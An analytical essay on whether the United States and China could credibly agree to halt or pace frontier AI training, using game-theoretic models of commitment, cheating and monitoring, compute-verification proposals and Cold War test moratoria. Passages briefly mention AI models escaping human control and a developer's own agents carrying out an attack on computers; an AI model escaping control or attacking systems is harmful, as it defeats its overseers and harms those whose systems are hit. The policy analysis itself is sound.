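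A *commitment problem* exists when both sides would prefer a deal to a fight but cannot reach one because at least one side would have an incentive to break it. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to a gunfight. Although they understand each other perfectly, neither can make a believable promise not to shoot without a sheriff to enforce it.

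A shift in power creates the same difficulty. In a simplified version of Fearon's model, with invented numbers, countries A and B divide something worth 100 a year for two years. B would have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war now, but only 20 per cent next year. A war costs each side 10, and the winner takes everything that is left.

If B attacks now, it expects 130, which is 70 per cent of 200 minus the cost of the war. A expects 50. Both would prefer a deal that gave B 67.5 each year, since B would get 135 in total and A would get 65. But next year B could get only 10 by fighting, and A would have no reason to offer it more. Even if A gave B all 100 this year, B would end up with 110, less than the 130 it expects from war. So B, the declining state, attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", as Fearon puts it, even though A meant no harm and both knew of a better deal.

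The same problem affects a promise to share the benefits of superintelligence. The leader would have to keep the promise after becoming so powerful that it no longer needed the follower's cooperation. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to this period and concludes that commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war. *Demonstrating Restraint* is somewhat more hopeful. It argues that reassurance would be very difficult if rivals were sure that the United States would gain a decisive lead and abuse it. If they were unsure, American promises would only have to keep their fear below the level at which they would attack.

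The two countries could split the income from superintelligence even if only one of them built it, provided that the owner would keep paying. The obstacle therefore seems to be a commitment problem, even if superintelligence looks like a prize that states can't divide. Fearon notes that states can usually get around indivisibility by trading one issue against another or making side payments. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that supposedly indivisible prizes are really commitment problems.

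A concession can shift the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted a few tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union went to war. The leader in AI makes a similar concession if it halts training. If it loses its lead, it will have less to bargain with when the two sides discuss how to end the halt.

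Fearon's theory also gives some grounds for optimism. In an assurance game, neither side would gain by breaking a joint halt, so there is no commitment problem in his sense. He finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to cooperate if coordination were their only difficulty, since they could talk. If both governments feared losing control of AI more than they wanted to win the race, they would mainly need to convince each other of that fear.

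### Why sincere leaders cannot bind their states

A leader may mean a promise and still be unable to keep it. In November 2026 President Trump told Xi Jinping that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump has two years left in office, and his successor could reverse his policy. If a promise has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year, it has a 59 per cent chance of surviving five years. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) already saw Washington's changing politics as a test of the détente.

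Governments are also divided at any given moment. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent had voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, but later played them down. The Commerce Department tightened the restrictions three days before Trump met Xi. A Chinese official hearing an American promise would have to guess which department would decide what it meant in practice.

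Companies can change a government's mind as well. The Trump administration reportedly considered acting against Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. American technology companies objected strongly, and the Center for American Progress notes that the government has not done so. Companies would have much more reason to lobby against a halt to their own main work than against action on foreign products, and each rumour of secret Chinese training that reached Washington would strengthen their case.

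Reaching AGI may also come to require less training time during the halt, because chips would keep improving and researchers could still find more efficient training methods on paper or in small experiments. Suppose a state would need two years of training to reach AGI when the halt begins, but only six months a few years later. The same government, with the same goals, would then be much more tempted to cheat. A rival that foresees this has a reason to distrust the promise from the start.

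### The threat of a future race

States deal with each other repeatedly, so a state that cheats may pay for it later. Abraham and colleagues add this to their RAND model by letting two countries choose between caution and racing in round after round until one of them develops AGI. The letters *p* and *C* have new meanings here:

- *p* is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round.
- *C* is what each country earns in a round without AGI if both are cautious, for instance from selling existing models.
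- *D* is what each earns in such a round if both race.
- *F* is what a country earns in such a round by racing alone.

As before, *g* is the value a country gains from racing because it has a better chance of being first, and *c* is the shared harm from the danger that racing creates.

Suppose both countries promise caution and threaten to race for ever if the other races once. Game theorists call this a *grim trigger*. A country that cheats gets one round's head start, and then both race until AGI arrives. The threat keeps both countries cautious if

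*c* + (*p*/(1 − *p*))(*C* − *D*) > (1 − *p*)*g* + *p*(*F* − *D*).

The left side is what a country loses by cheating. Cheating brings on the shared danger *c* and replaces the income from joint caution with the income from a race. The expected number of rounds without AGI is *p*/(1 − *p*). The right side is what the country gains by cheating. Its head start helps only if AGI arrives in that round, which has probability 1 − *p*. Otherwise the country earns *F* for one round before the race lowers its income to *D*.

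RAND gives this condition without numbers. The arithmetic below uses the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with *g* = 1.2 and *c* = 1, and sets *C* = 1, *D* = 0.8 and *F* = 1.2.

| | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from the shared danger | 1 | 1 |
| Loss of later income | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| **Total loss from cheating** | **1.2** | **1.02** |
| Gain from the head start | 0.6 | 1.08 |
| Gain in income this round | 0.2 | 0.04 |
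| **Total gain from cheating** | **0.8** | **1.12** |

When AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in each round, a country loses more than it gains by cheating, so both countries stay cautious, even though a single round on its own would be a prisoner's dilemma. When the chance is 90 per cent, cheating becomes worthwhile. The cheat will probably win before its rival can respond, so the rival's threat to race in later rounds does little to deter it.

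With these numbers, the threat fails only when *p* is below about 0.19, which means AGI would have to be very likely in each round. This is partly because *c* is nearly as large as *g*. If *c* were 0.2, the threat would fail whenever *p* was below about 0.69. Governments that see little danger in racing can therefore trust each other only if AGI is much further away.

The length of a round also matters, which in practice is how long a country can race before its rival notices and responds. If we ignore interim income, cheating is worthwhile when the chance of AGI arriving in that time exceeds *c*/*g*, which is 83 per cent in the example. A year of secret racing has a 46 per cent chance of success if AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each month, and a 93 per cent chance if the monthly figure is 20 per cent, so cheating is worthwhile only in the second case. Better monitoring would help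 by shortening the rounds.

### How a pause unravels from the end

If countries expect caution to end eventually, they may abandon it long before then. Suppose both countries know that *p* is 0.5 this year but will fall to 0.1 next year and stay there. They expect a race next year whatever happens now, so threatening to start one then deters neither country. With the numbers above, a country gains 0.2 by racing alone this year. Both therefore race this year, although they would have stayed cautious if *p* had remained at 0.5.

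Abraham and colleagues note that if two players know exactly how many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma they will play, they defect in every one. In the last round they have no future cooperation to lose, so both defect. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this reasoning *backward induction*. Cooperation can survive if the number of rounds is unknown or infinite and the players care enough about the future.

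This is a weaker objection to a moratorium with a fixed end date than it seems, because the two governments would still have to deal with each other over trade, Taiwan and much else after it expired. A country caught cheating in the last month could be punished for it in those disputes. The unravelling is more worrying if AGI would end the relationship by leaving one side powerless. Fearon makes this point about his gunslingers. Repeated play cannot protect them, however long they expect to live as neighbours, because a man shot in the back can't retaliate.

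RAND's model leaves out some things that would make a pause harder to keep. It treats *p* as fixed, whereas racing would presumably bring AGI closer and leave less time to punish a cheat. Carrying out the grim trigger after one violation would also leave both countries worse off than returning to caution, so a cheat may hope that its rival will relent. The threat of a shorter punishment would be easier to believe but would deter less.

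### Agreements that leave less to gain

If promises fail because countries gain by cheating, negotiators can try to reduce that gain. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares possible AI agreements to find which would least increase the first defector's chance of winning. By this test, an agreement on pacing looks better than a halt. In the earlier RAND examples, a lone racer gained 1.2 against a cautious rival and 3 against a rival that had stopped, because a rival that is still moving is harder to outpace. The paper on hardware-enabled guarantees adds that an agreement is more stable the more it reduces the chance of catastrophe, since a country that abandons it gives up more safety.

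Small steps could also help. Fearon notes that a strategic concession need not lead to war if the two sides can divide it into parts and adjust the balance as they go. The danger of war arises when even the smallest possible concession causes a sudden jump in power. Two governments could each cut the computing power they use for frontier training by a tenth, then cut again if the other had complied. A country that cheated after the first cut would gain little. This would work less well if a small amount of extra training could produce a sudden leap in capability.

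Some useful promises don't require trust, because the country making them would want to keep them anyway. The Center for American Progress wants the United States and China to publish their research on keeping AI systems under control. It argues that the United States might gain by publishing some of its work even if China did not, because Americans would be safer if Chinese models were less likely to escape control. But a promise to stop frontier training is attractive only if the other side stops too.

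### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

Anthropic's safety policy shows how competition can weaken a promise. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in a revision that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The stated concern was competition, since a company that paused alone would slow its own development while its rivals continued.

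Anthropic may have been sincere when it made the pledge, but it wrote the policy itself and could rewrite it, which it did as the race grew closer. The new version is weaker but in one respect easier to believe, because it no longer promises something the company would have strong reasons not to do. Anthropic has since said that the industry should adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. Amodei also said in November that Anthropic would stop if he came to think safe development was impossible, but again only the company can enforce that promise.

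The example is only a partial guide to how states would behave. A government can make all the companies in its territory follow the same rules, acting as the sheriff that Fearon's gunslingers lack. Illinois, for example, will require independent audits of frontier developers from January 2028. No authority can enforce rules on both the United States and China. States also have more to fear from falling behind, because they could be invaded, while a company would at worst go bankrupt. But states, unlike companies, can respond to a broken promise with tariffs or chip controls.

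Anthropic's original pledge was also unilateral. The company's retreat from it is good evidence that a unilateral promise to stop weakens under competition, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would have broken an agreement its rivals were keeping.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI without promising to slow down. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in terminology. The White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese State Council refers to AI.

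The channel will need rules before it is of much use. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other. He thinks an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would probably meet that threshold. The channel could help after an accident like OpenAI's in July, but only once the developer had traced the attack to its own agents.

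In a speech in November, Bessent said the dialogue was under way. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human taking part. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), described Xi's message more broadly, as a call to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

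The military agreement is easier to believe than a halt would be, because neither leader is likely to want a machine to start a war. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he called for American laboratories to keep their lead. These steps could reduce misperception and perhaps persuade each government that the other is really worried, but none of them addresses the commitment problem. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September results may already be near the limit of what the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

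Beijing also doubts American promises. Before the September talks, a post by the state broadcaster CCTV said that the two countries should separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and that the United States should first prove that any rules bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the American government has largely proved this. The government has used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks, and it has got OpenAI to limit the release of another. But it keeps its framework for reviewing models secret, so Chinese officials cannot see what the rules require or when American officials make exceptions. Publishing the framework would make it better evidence of American restraint.

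### Power and promises in nuclear non-proliferation

Some supporters of restraint want an AI version of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion article in the Free Beacon, argues that the treaty achieved little. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when it was ratified, and four more have acquired them since. The treaty did not deter North Korea or Pakistan. The article says most American allies went without nuclear weapons because they believed the United States would defend them. Israel built its arsenal when American support was uncertain, and South Korea and Japan are now reconsidering whether to go without one for the same reason.

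American protection is a plausible reason for the restraint of countries such as Japan, but the list of countries that built the bomb anyway is weaker evidence about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty than it seems. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so they broke no promise under it. North Korea joined but later withdrew. We also can't tell from the small number of new nuclear states why other countries didn't build the bomb. Many may never have wanted one, and those that did could have held back because of protection, pressure, the treaty or a mixture. To separate these causes, we would need to compare countries that wanted the bomb and had similar protection but different treaty obligations.

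The contrast between power and promises is also overstated. An American guarantee to defend Japan is a promise, and keeping it could mean a nuclear war. Japanese leaders have still believed it for decades. American troops in Japan make it more credible, because an attack would probably kill Americans too. If American guarantees did stop the spread of nuclear weapons, states can believe a promise when whoever makes it has strong reasons to keep it, which agrees with Fearon's theory.

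The non-proliferation record applies better to third countries than to the United States and China. If those two agreed to halt, they could jointly offer smaller states access to their existing models, or refuse to sell chips to any state that kept training. Neither has similar leverage over the other. China does not rely on American protection, and the United States could not offer to defend it against American AI.

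## What inspection can do against secret training

Inspection can make cheating slower and smaller and raise the chance that the other side finds out while it can still respond, though it cannot make a government want to keep its promise to stop. How well it works depends on which parts of frontier training an outsider can see.

### What outsiders can see

Chips are the easiest part of secret training to track, because frontier training needs thousands of them and few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits on these chips. China is building its own chip supply chain, which foreigners could inspect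 only with Chinese permission.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they are big and use a lot of power. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 leading chips is easy to find, and that one with 10,000 is probably easy too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and think that sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten verification methods by how much cooperation they need. A state can use some of them alone, such as satellite imagery. Others require the rival to let inspectors in, and a third group requires an agreement about the chips themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors could begin immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. The high-tech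 alternative is a chip that proves its location remotely.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to determine what the chips are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Training moves far more data between chips than answering questions does, so an agreement could allow only slow cables between them. Inspectors could also measure power, heat and network traffic. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns against relying on totals alone, such as the number of operations behind a model or the share of chips used for training.

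Research is the hardest part to observe, since a few people can devise a better training method with very little equipment. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, informers and intelligence. It would help them that perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, according to Scher and colleagues.

### Finding out in time

Suppose China secretly resumes training while the United States keeps to a joint halt. Discovering this helps the United States only if it can restart before China catches up. In Gan's model, the time to detect the secret training plus the time to respond must therefore be shorter than the time China needs to catch up.

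An inspection standard that is good enough at the start of a halt may not remain so. If China needs 12 months to catch up, an inspectorate that discovers cheating within 10 months leaves the United States at least two months to restart training. If China later needs only 8.6 months, the same inspectorate could discover the cheating after China has already overtaken the United States. A halt that is due to end soon is safer in this respect. When only five months remain, the United States can be exposed for five months at most, because it will then resume training anyway.

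### An agreement to stop

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone. They have drafted a treaty to prevent it, with the United States and China in charge. It sets its limits by the number of operations used in training:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
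- Nobody may put more than 10^23 operations into further training of a model that already exists.
- A run above 10^22 operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Smaller runs need no permission.

This proposal goes further than a moratorium on frontier training. Its highest limit on training compute is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. People could go on using existing models, but developers could not repeat much of the training they have already done.

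Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues chose this number to fit the training limits. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Countries would have 120 days to find and register their chips, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

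The treaty also bans research that leads towards superintelligence, because better methods would undermine a limit on computing power. The number of operations needed to reach a given capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 120 in four years. Inspectors who could easily find the larger site would struggle to find the smaller one.

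If a country cheated or refused to join, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt its project by other means. That would bring back the dangers of sabotage, though under rules the parties had agreed in advance.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their proposal. Because countries would keep their chips, a country that expelled the inspectors might build superintelligence before anyone could stop it. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend the time needed to a decade or more, but people would lose the benefits of existing AI. A state might also run a secret project, inspections might leak sensitive information, and the United States would give up its lead. The two powers could not succeed alone, because Scher and colleagues expect that without enforcement elsewhere, the next-best country would catch up within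 a couple of years.

One of their assumptions is already less secure. In August 2025 they judged that existing models could not do much to advance AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on training and worry less about how people used the models. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to speed up its own development, inspectors would also have to check whether declared data centres were using models to do AI research, which is much harder than checking for the training of a new model.

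### An agreement to advance together

The AI Futures Project would let AI keep improving under joint control. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario in which the United States makes only good decisions and other countries behave as they normally would. The two governments reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes how the deal works. The two countries jointly control the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through sales records. They move all the chips into declared data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. Companies continue to train and sell models there, below a capability limit that both countries raise at the same time.

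The AI Futures Project wants research to be public, so that neither country has to wonder what the other has discovered. It also wants most progress to come from additional chips, and tries to hold back better algorithms. This makes progress easier to reverse, because governments can switch off a data centre but cannot make people forget an algorithm.

| | MIRI agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Weaker than today's best | Better ones, up to a shared ceiling |
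| Chips | Declared if in groups above 16 H100s | Nearly all in jointly audited data centres |
| Research towards stronger AI | Banned | Public, with limits on better algorithms |
| How long it lasts | Until superintelligence is safe, perhaps decades | Until about 2040 |

Alexander thinks China might agree because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. That gain for China will make it harder to win support for the plan in Washington.

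The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. China might hide the other 1.5 per cent and train a military AI on them, but the project calculates that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way. Alexander gives this as one reason to finish within a decade or two. He also expects the agreement to decay, and thinks that efficient algorithms may eventually let someone train a dangerous model on university equipment. No deal between rivals would then be safe, since anyone could hide that little equipment.

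Open research could also help whoever runs the hidden 1.5 per cent of chips. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic proposed secrecy instead, with American and Chinese officials inside each other's laboratories and harsh penalties for telling outsiders about discoveries. Another commenter pointed out that if both governments learned of an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, either could use it in secret, and counting chips would no longer reassure anyone. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that openness could let people learn which developments are frightening and stop them.

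*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains how the two governments would see each other's computing but not how they would make decisions. They might, for example, see the same test results and disagree about whether to raise the ceiling. The MIRI treaty requires the two governments to agree before they change anything, so a disagreement leaves the limits where they are.

### How much monitoring would deter cheating

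Neither plan depends on catching every cheat, because a country may comply if it thinks it might be caught. Gan calculates how likely discovery must be. In this game, the leader proposes a level of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then decides whether to keep to the halt or secretly advance. Before the cost of monitoring, a country's payoffs are:

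| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival does not answer in time | 3.2 |
| Both keep to the halt | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries would race. A country that discovers a breakout in time will restart its own training, since a race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth only 0.6. Its threat to respond is therefore believable.

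Let *m* be the rate at which monitoring would expose a cheat, in discoveries per month, and let *w* be the response window in months. The chance that a breakout stays hidden for the whole window is e^(−*mw*). A cheat gets 3.2 if it stays hidden and 1.0 if its rival finds out, which comes to 1.0 + 2.2e^(−*mw*) on average. Keeping to the halt is worth 2.5. Cheating therefore does not pay if 2.2e^(−*mw*) is at most 1.5, which means

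*m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/*w* = 0.383/*w*.

The countries also have to be willing to pay. Monitoring costs each of them 27*m*, and a halt is better than a race only if 2.5 − 27*m* is at least 1.0. This gives

*m* ≤ 1.5/27 = 0.0556.

Both conditions can hold only if 0.383/*w* is at most 0.0556, so the response window *w* must be at least 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than the halt is worth.

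At the start of the halt, when the window is 12 months, a detection rate of only 0.032 per month is enough to deter cheating. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to expose a secret programme, but would have a 32 per cent chance of doing so within the window. That chance is enough because success would raise a cheat's payoff only from 2.5 to 3.2, while discovery would lower it to 1.0.

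A country that did cheat would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Many governments would find this alarming, because they could not be sure that a rival weighed its gains and losses as the model assumes. To cut the chance of success to 10 per cent, the countries would need six times as much monitoring, which would cost each of them 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the halt. Even if each country spent everything it gained from the halt on monitoring, a breakout would succeed about half the time.

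### Why the halt gets harder to keep

The response window shrinks during a halt, even if nobody cheats. Countries keep installing chips, so a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and needs less time to reach the level at which the leader stopped. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months.

| Months into the halt | Catch-up time | Discovery rate needed | Value of the halt after paying for monitoring |
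|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months and the countries can no longer sustain the halt. By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but each country would rather race, because racing has a payoff of 1.0 and halting leaves it with only 0.70 after paying for inspections. The gap between the two countries' models would be the same as on the first day, so an observer who looked only at the models would see no change.

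The date depends heavily on the inputs. These are Gan's results for a planned halt of 36 months:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the halt can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | the halt cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
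| The follower's own research is twice as fast | 8.0 |
| The countries are level, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are level, and a six-month lead is decisive | the halt cannot start |

Cheaper monitoring helps most. If monitoring cost half as much, the halt could hold until month 31.8. By then the halt would be so close to its end that the leader would resume training before a cheater could catch up.

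The agreement could also require the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and have inspectors check this. In Gan's illustration, this cuts the risk of disaster during a halt from 10 to 6.8 per cent and raises the value of the halt from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less reason to cheat and is willing to pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.4 months is long enough.

The row with a faster follower may be closest to the real contest, because the Institute for Progress's estimate of computing power implies that Chinese research is about twice as fast as Gan assumes. In that case, the halt could hold for only eight months.

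These dates are not forecasts, because Gan invented the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and says there is no evidence to guide estimates of how much each country values survival and control. The model leaves out false alarms, although an inspector's mistake could end a halt that both sides were keeping. It also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. In Gan's simulation, a follower that broke out on the first day would pass the waiting leader, but the leader would still finish first after the halt ended. The breakout would be worth attempting only if the follower gained something from its temporary lead, perhaps by using better hacking tools while it had them.

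The payoffs also assume a much less dangerous race than the scenario behind Gan's other results, in which a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than join a race, as in a game of chicken, so a cheat would not need to fear a response. Safety research would eventually make a race survivable enough for the leader's threat to join it to be believable, but the halt could hold only from about month 6 to month 10. Extreme danger therefore does not always make an agreement easier to keep.

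### Limiting what a cheat can use

In Gan's game, a country that cheats runs its whole research programme in secret. It could not do this if auditors watched nearly all its chips. If it had hidden only 1.5 per cent of them, the secret project would move at about 12 per cent of the country's normal speed, by Gan's rule that quadrupling computing power doubles research speed. An advance that normally takes one year would then take about eight. This rough calculation ignores better algorithms and anything the project copies, but it gives some support to the AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade.

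Counting chips can lengthen the response window even if inspectors never find the secret project. With eight years to respond, a low rate of discovery is enough. Money may do more good if spent on finding the last few per cent of chips than on closer surveillance of data centres that both sides already know about.

Counting chips helps much less against an open breakout, in which a country expels the inspectors and uses all its chips. The rival would know at once and could do the same, so the first country would gain only a short head start. But the larger the stock of chips, the further that country could get before its rival was ready. Plan A allows the stock to grow because chips are easier to control than algorithms. The MIRI treaty lets the two governments limit annual chip production so that nobody can build up a reserve for a breakout. Some participants in the discussion of the AI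 Futures Project's plan also preferred heavy limits on computing power, and one thought such limits could gain 15 to 30 years without a ban on better algorithms.

### What inspectors learn

Governments may refuse inspections even if they intend to comply. According to Gan, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. Inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also learn how to defeat or overtake the state that let them in.

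This problem is severe for AI. An inspector who reads a training run's code to check that it uses only approved methods may learn the method that gives a laboratory its lead. The leader has more to lose than the follower, because the follower could use what it learned to catch up. A register of data centres could also serve as a list of targets for sabotage. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in chips being easier to disable when their locations are known, but a government that expected an attack would have the same reason to hide some.

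Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, but a loss of security is easy to add. Suppose inspections expose secrets worth 0.5 to each country, a third of what it gains from the halt. Each will then spend at most 1.0 on monitoring, so the shortest workable window rises from 6.9 to 10.3 months. Catch-up time falls below 10.3 months just before the sixth month, so the halt can hold for less than six months instead of nearly 19. If the secrets were worth more than about 0.64, the countries could not agree to a halt at all.

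Plan A would have laboratories publish most of their research, which would leave little for inspectors to steal. But the United States would have to give up much of its lead before it knew whether China would keep its side of the deal. Inspections could also still reveal military work or customers' private data.

Inspectors could check a developer's claims without taking its secrets with them. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, they would examine code and data on site, and the host would log what they saw. They could not remove data or storage devices. At sensitive sites, automatic checks would replace some visits by foreign inspectors.

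In one such check, a developer declares what its chips have done, and inspectors rerun randomly chosen pieces of that work on a sealed machine and compare the results. The machine needs to report only whether they match. If 1 per cent of the declared pieces were false, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The machine is the difficult part, because the inspectors must be sure that the host has not rigged it and the host must be sure that it does not send out secrets. The check also does not cover chips that the host never declared.

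In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) conclude that there are workable ways to verify some AI agreements, and that near-term research and government policy could make them cheaper and less threatening to security. They are much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where inspectors would face severe political resistance. A halt to frontier training avoids much of that difficulty because inspectors can concentrate on data centres rather than weapons.

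The least intrusive tools are not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips able to resist secret tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. They think countries could add such protections to existing chips in one or two years if inspectors were already tracking those chips. *Introducing Plan A* also gives one or two years for its monitoring equipment. If the two governments agreed to a halt tomorrow, they would have to begin with foreign inspectors inside their data centres, which is the most revealing kind of inspection. On Gan's figures, building the tools early, as the company staff's letter of July 2026 proposed, would help in two ways, because cheaper monitoring lets a halt last longer, and a halt that did not have to wait for the tools could begin when there were fewer chips in the world.

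## What happened when states stopped weapons programmes first

The least intrusive inspection tools are still years away, so a government that wanted a joint halt soon might have to stop first and hope that its rival followed. Critics of a moratorium say the rival would take advantage. The United States and the Soviet Union made several such first moves with nuclear and biological weapons between 1958 and 1991, and archives now show fairly well what happened next.

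### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was ending its nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one. McDonnell concludes in *Working with the Adversary* (2023) that Moscow timed the offer to its own short-term advantage. President Eisenhower complained that the Soviet statement added "in small type" that Moscow might test again if the American series went ahead.

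Eisenhower went ahead and added tests so that his laboratories could collect as much data as possible before any pause. The Defense Department expected a pause to hurt the United States militarily, while his science adviser, James Killian, thought it would preserve the American lead. In August Eisenhower offered to stop testing from 31 October. The Soviet Union abandoned its own halt and carried out 17 tests in September and October, and another two in the first days of November. Eisenhower disregarded the last two, and both countries then stopped for nearly three years.

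The United States and the Soviet Union kept their arsenals and used the pause in nuclear testing to negotiate a permanent ban. The talks failed over inspection. In January 1959 new data suggested that instruments could detect underground explosions only above about 20 kilotons, roughly the power of the Nagasaki bomb, rather than the 5 kilotons experts had previously thought. The United States therefore wanted many inspections, but the Soviet Union would accept only three a year. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Moscow feared that inspectors would find out how much it had exaggerated its stock of usable weapons.

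American intelligence agencies had no evidence of secret Soviet nuclear tests. In April 1961 they judged such tests unlikely, because exposure would be too embarrassing for Moscow. But fear of secret tests still turned officials against the testing moratorium. In June, after a hostile summit in Vienna, President Kennedy told congressional leaders that the main question was how to break off the test-ban talks so that the Soviets would seem responsible.

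The Soviet Union ended the testing moratorium before Kennedy did. It announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and exploded a bomb two days later. In 1959 it had promised not to test for as long as the United States and Britain also held off. Eisenhower had approved some experiments, each with a nuclear yield below that of a pound of TNT, and France had begun testing in 1960. But neither the United States nor Britain had exploded a bomb, so the Soviet Union broke its promise, though it did so openly. That October it set off the most powerful bomb ever tested, at about 50 megatons.

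The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September. Historians whom McDonnell cites think scientists learned little from these tests because they had prepared them in a hurry. So the Soviet Union gained some months of useful testing by being ready first. This did not endanger the United States, because it had ten times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, as it learned that same year.

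### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests

Khrushchev soon wanted to try again, and he wrote to Kennedy urging an end "once and for all to nuclear tests" seven months before Kennedy made his own offer, according to American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013). On 10 June 1963 Kennedy declared that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. "We will not be the first to resume," he said in a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, adding that his declaration was no substitute for a binding treaty. Just over six weeks later, negotiators in Moscow initialled a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

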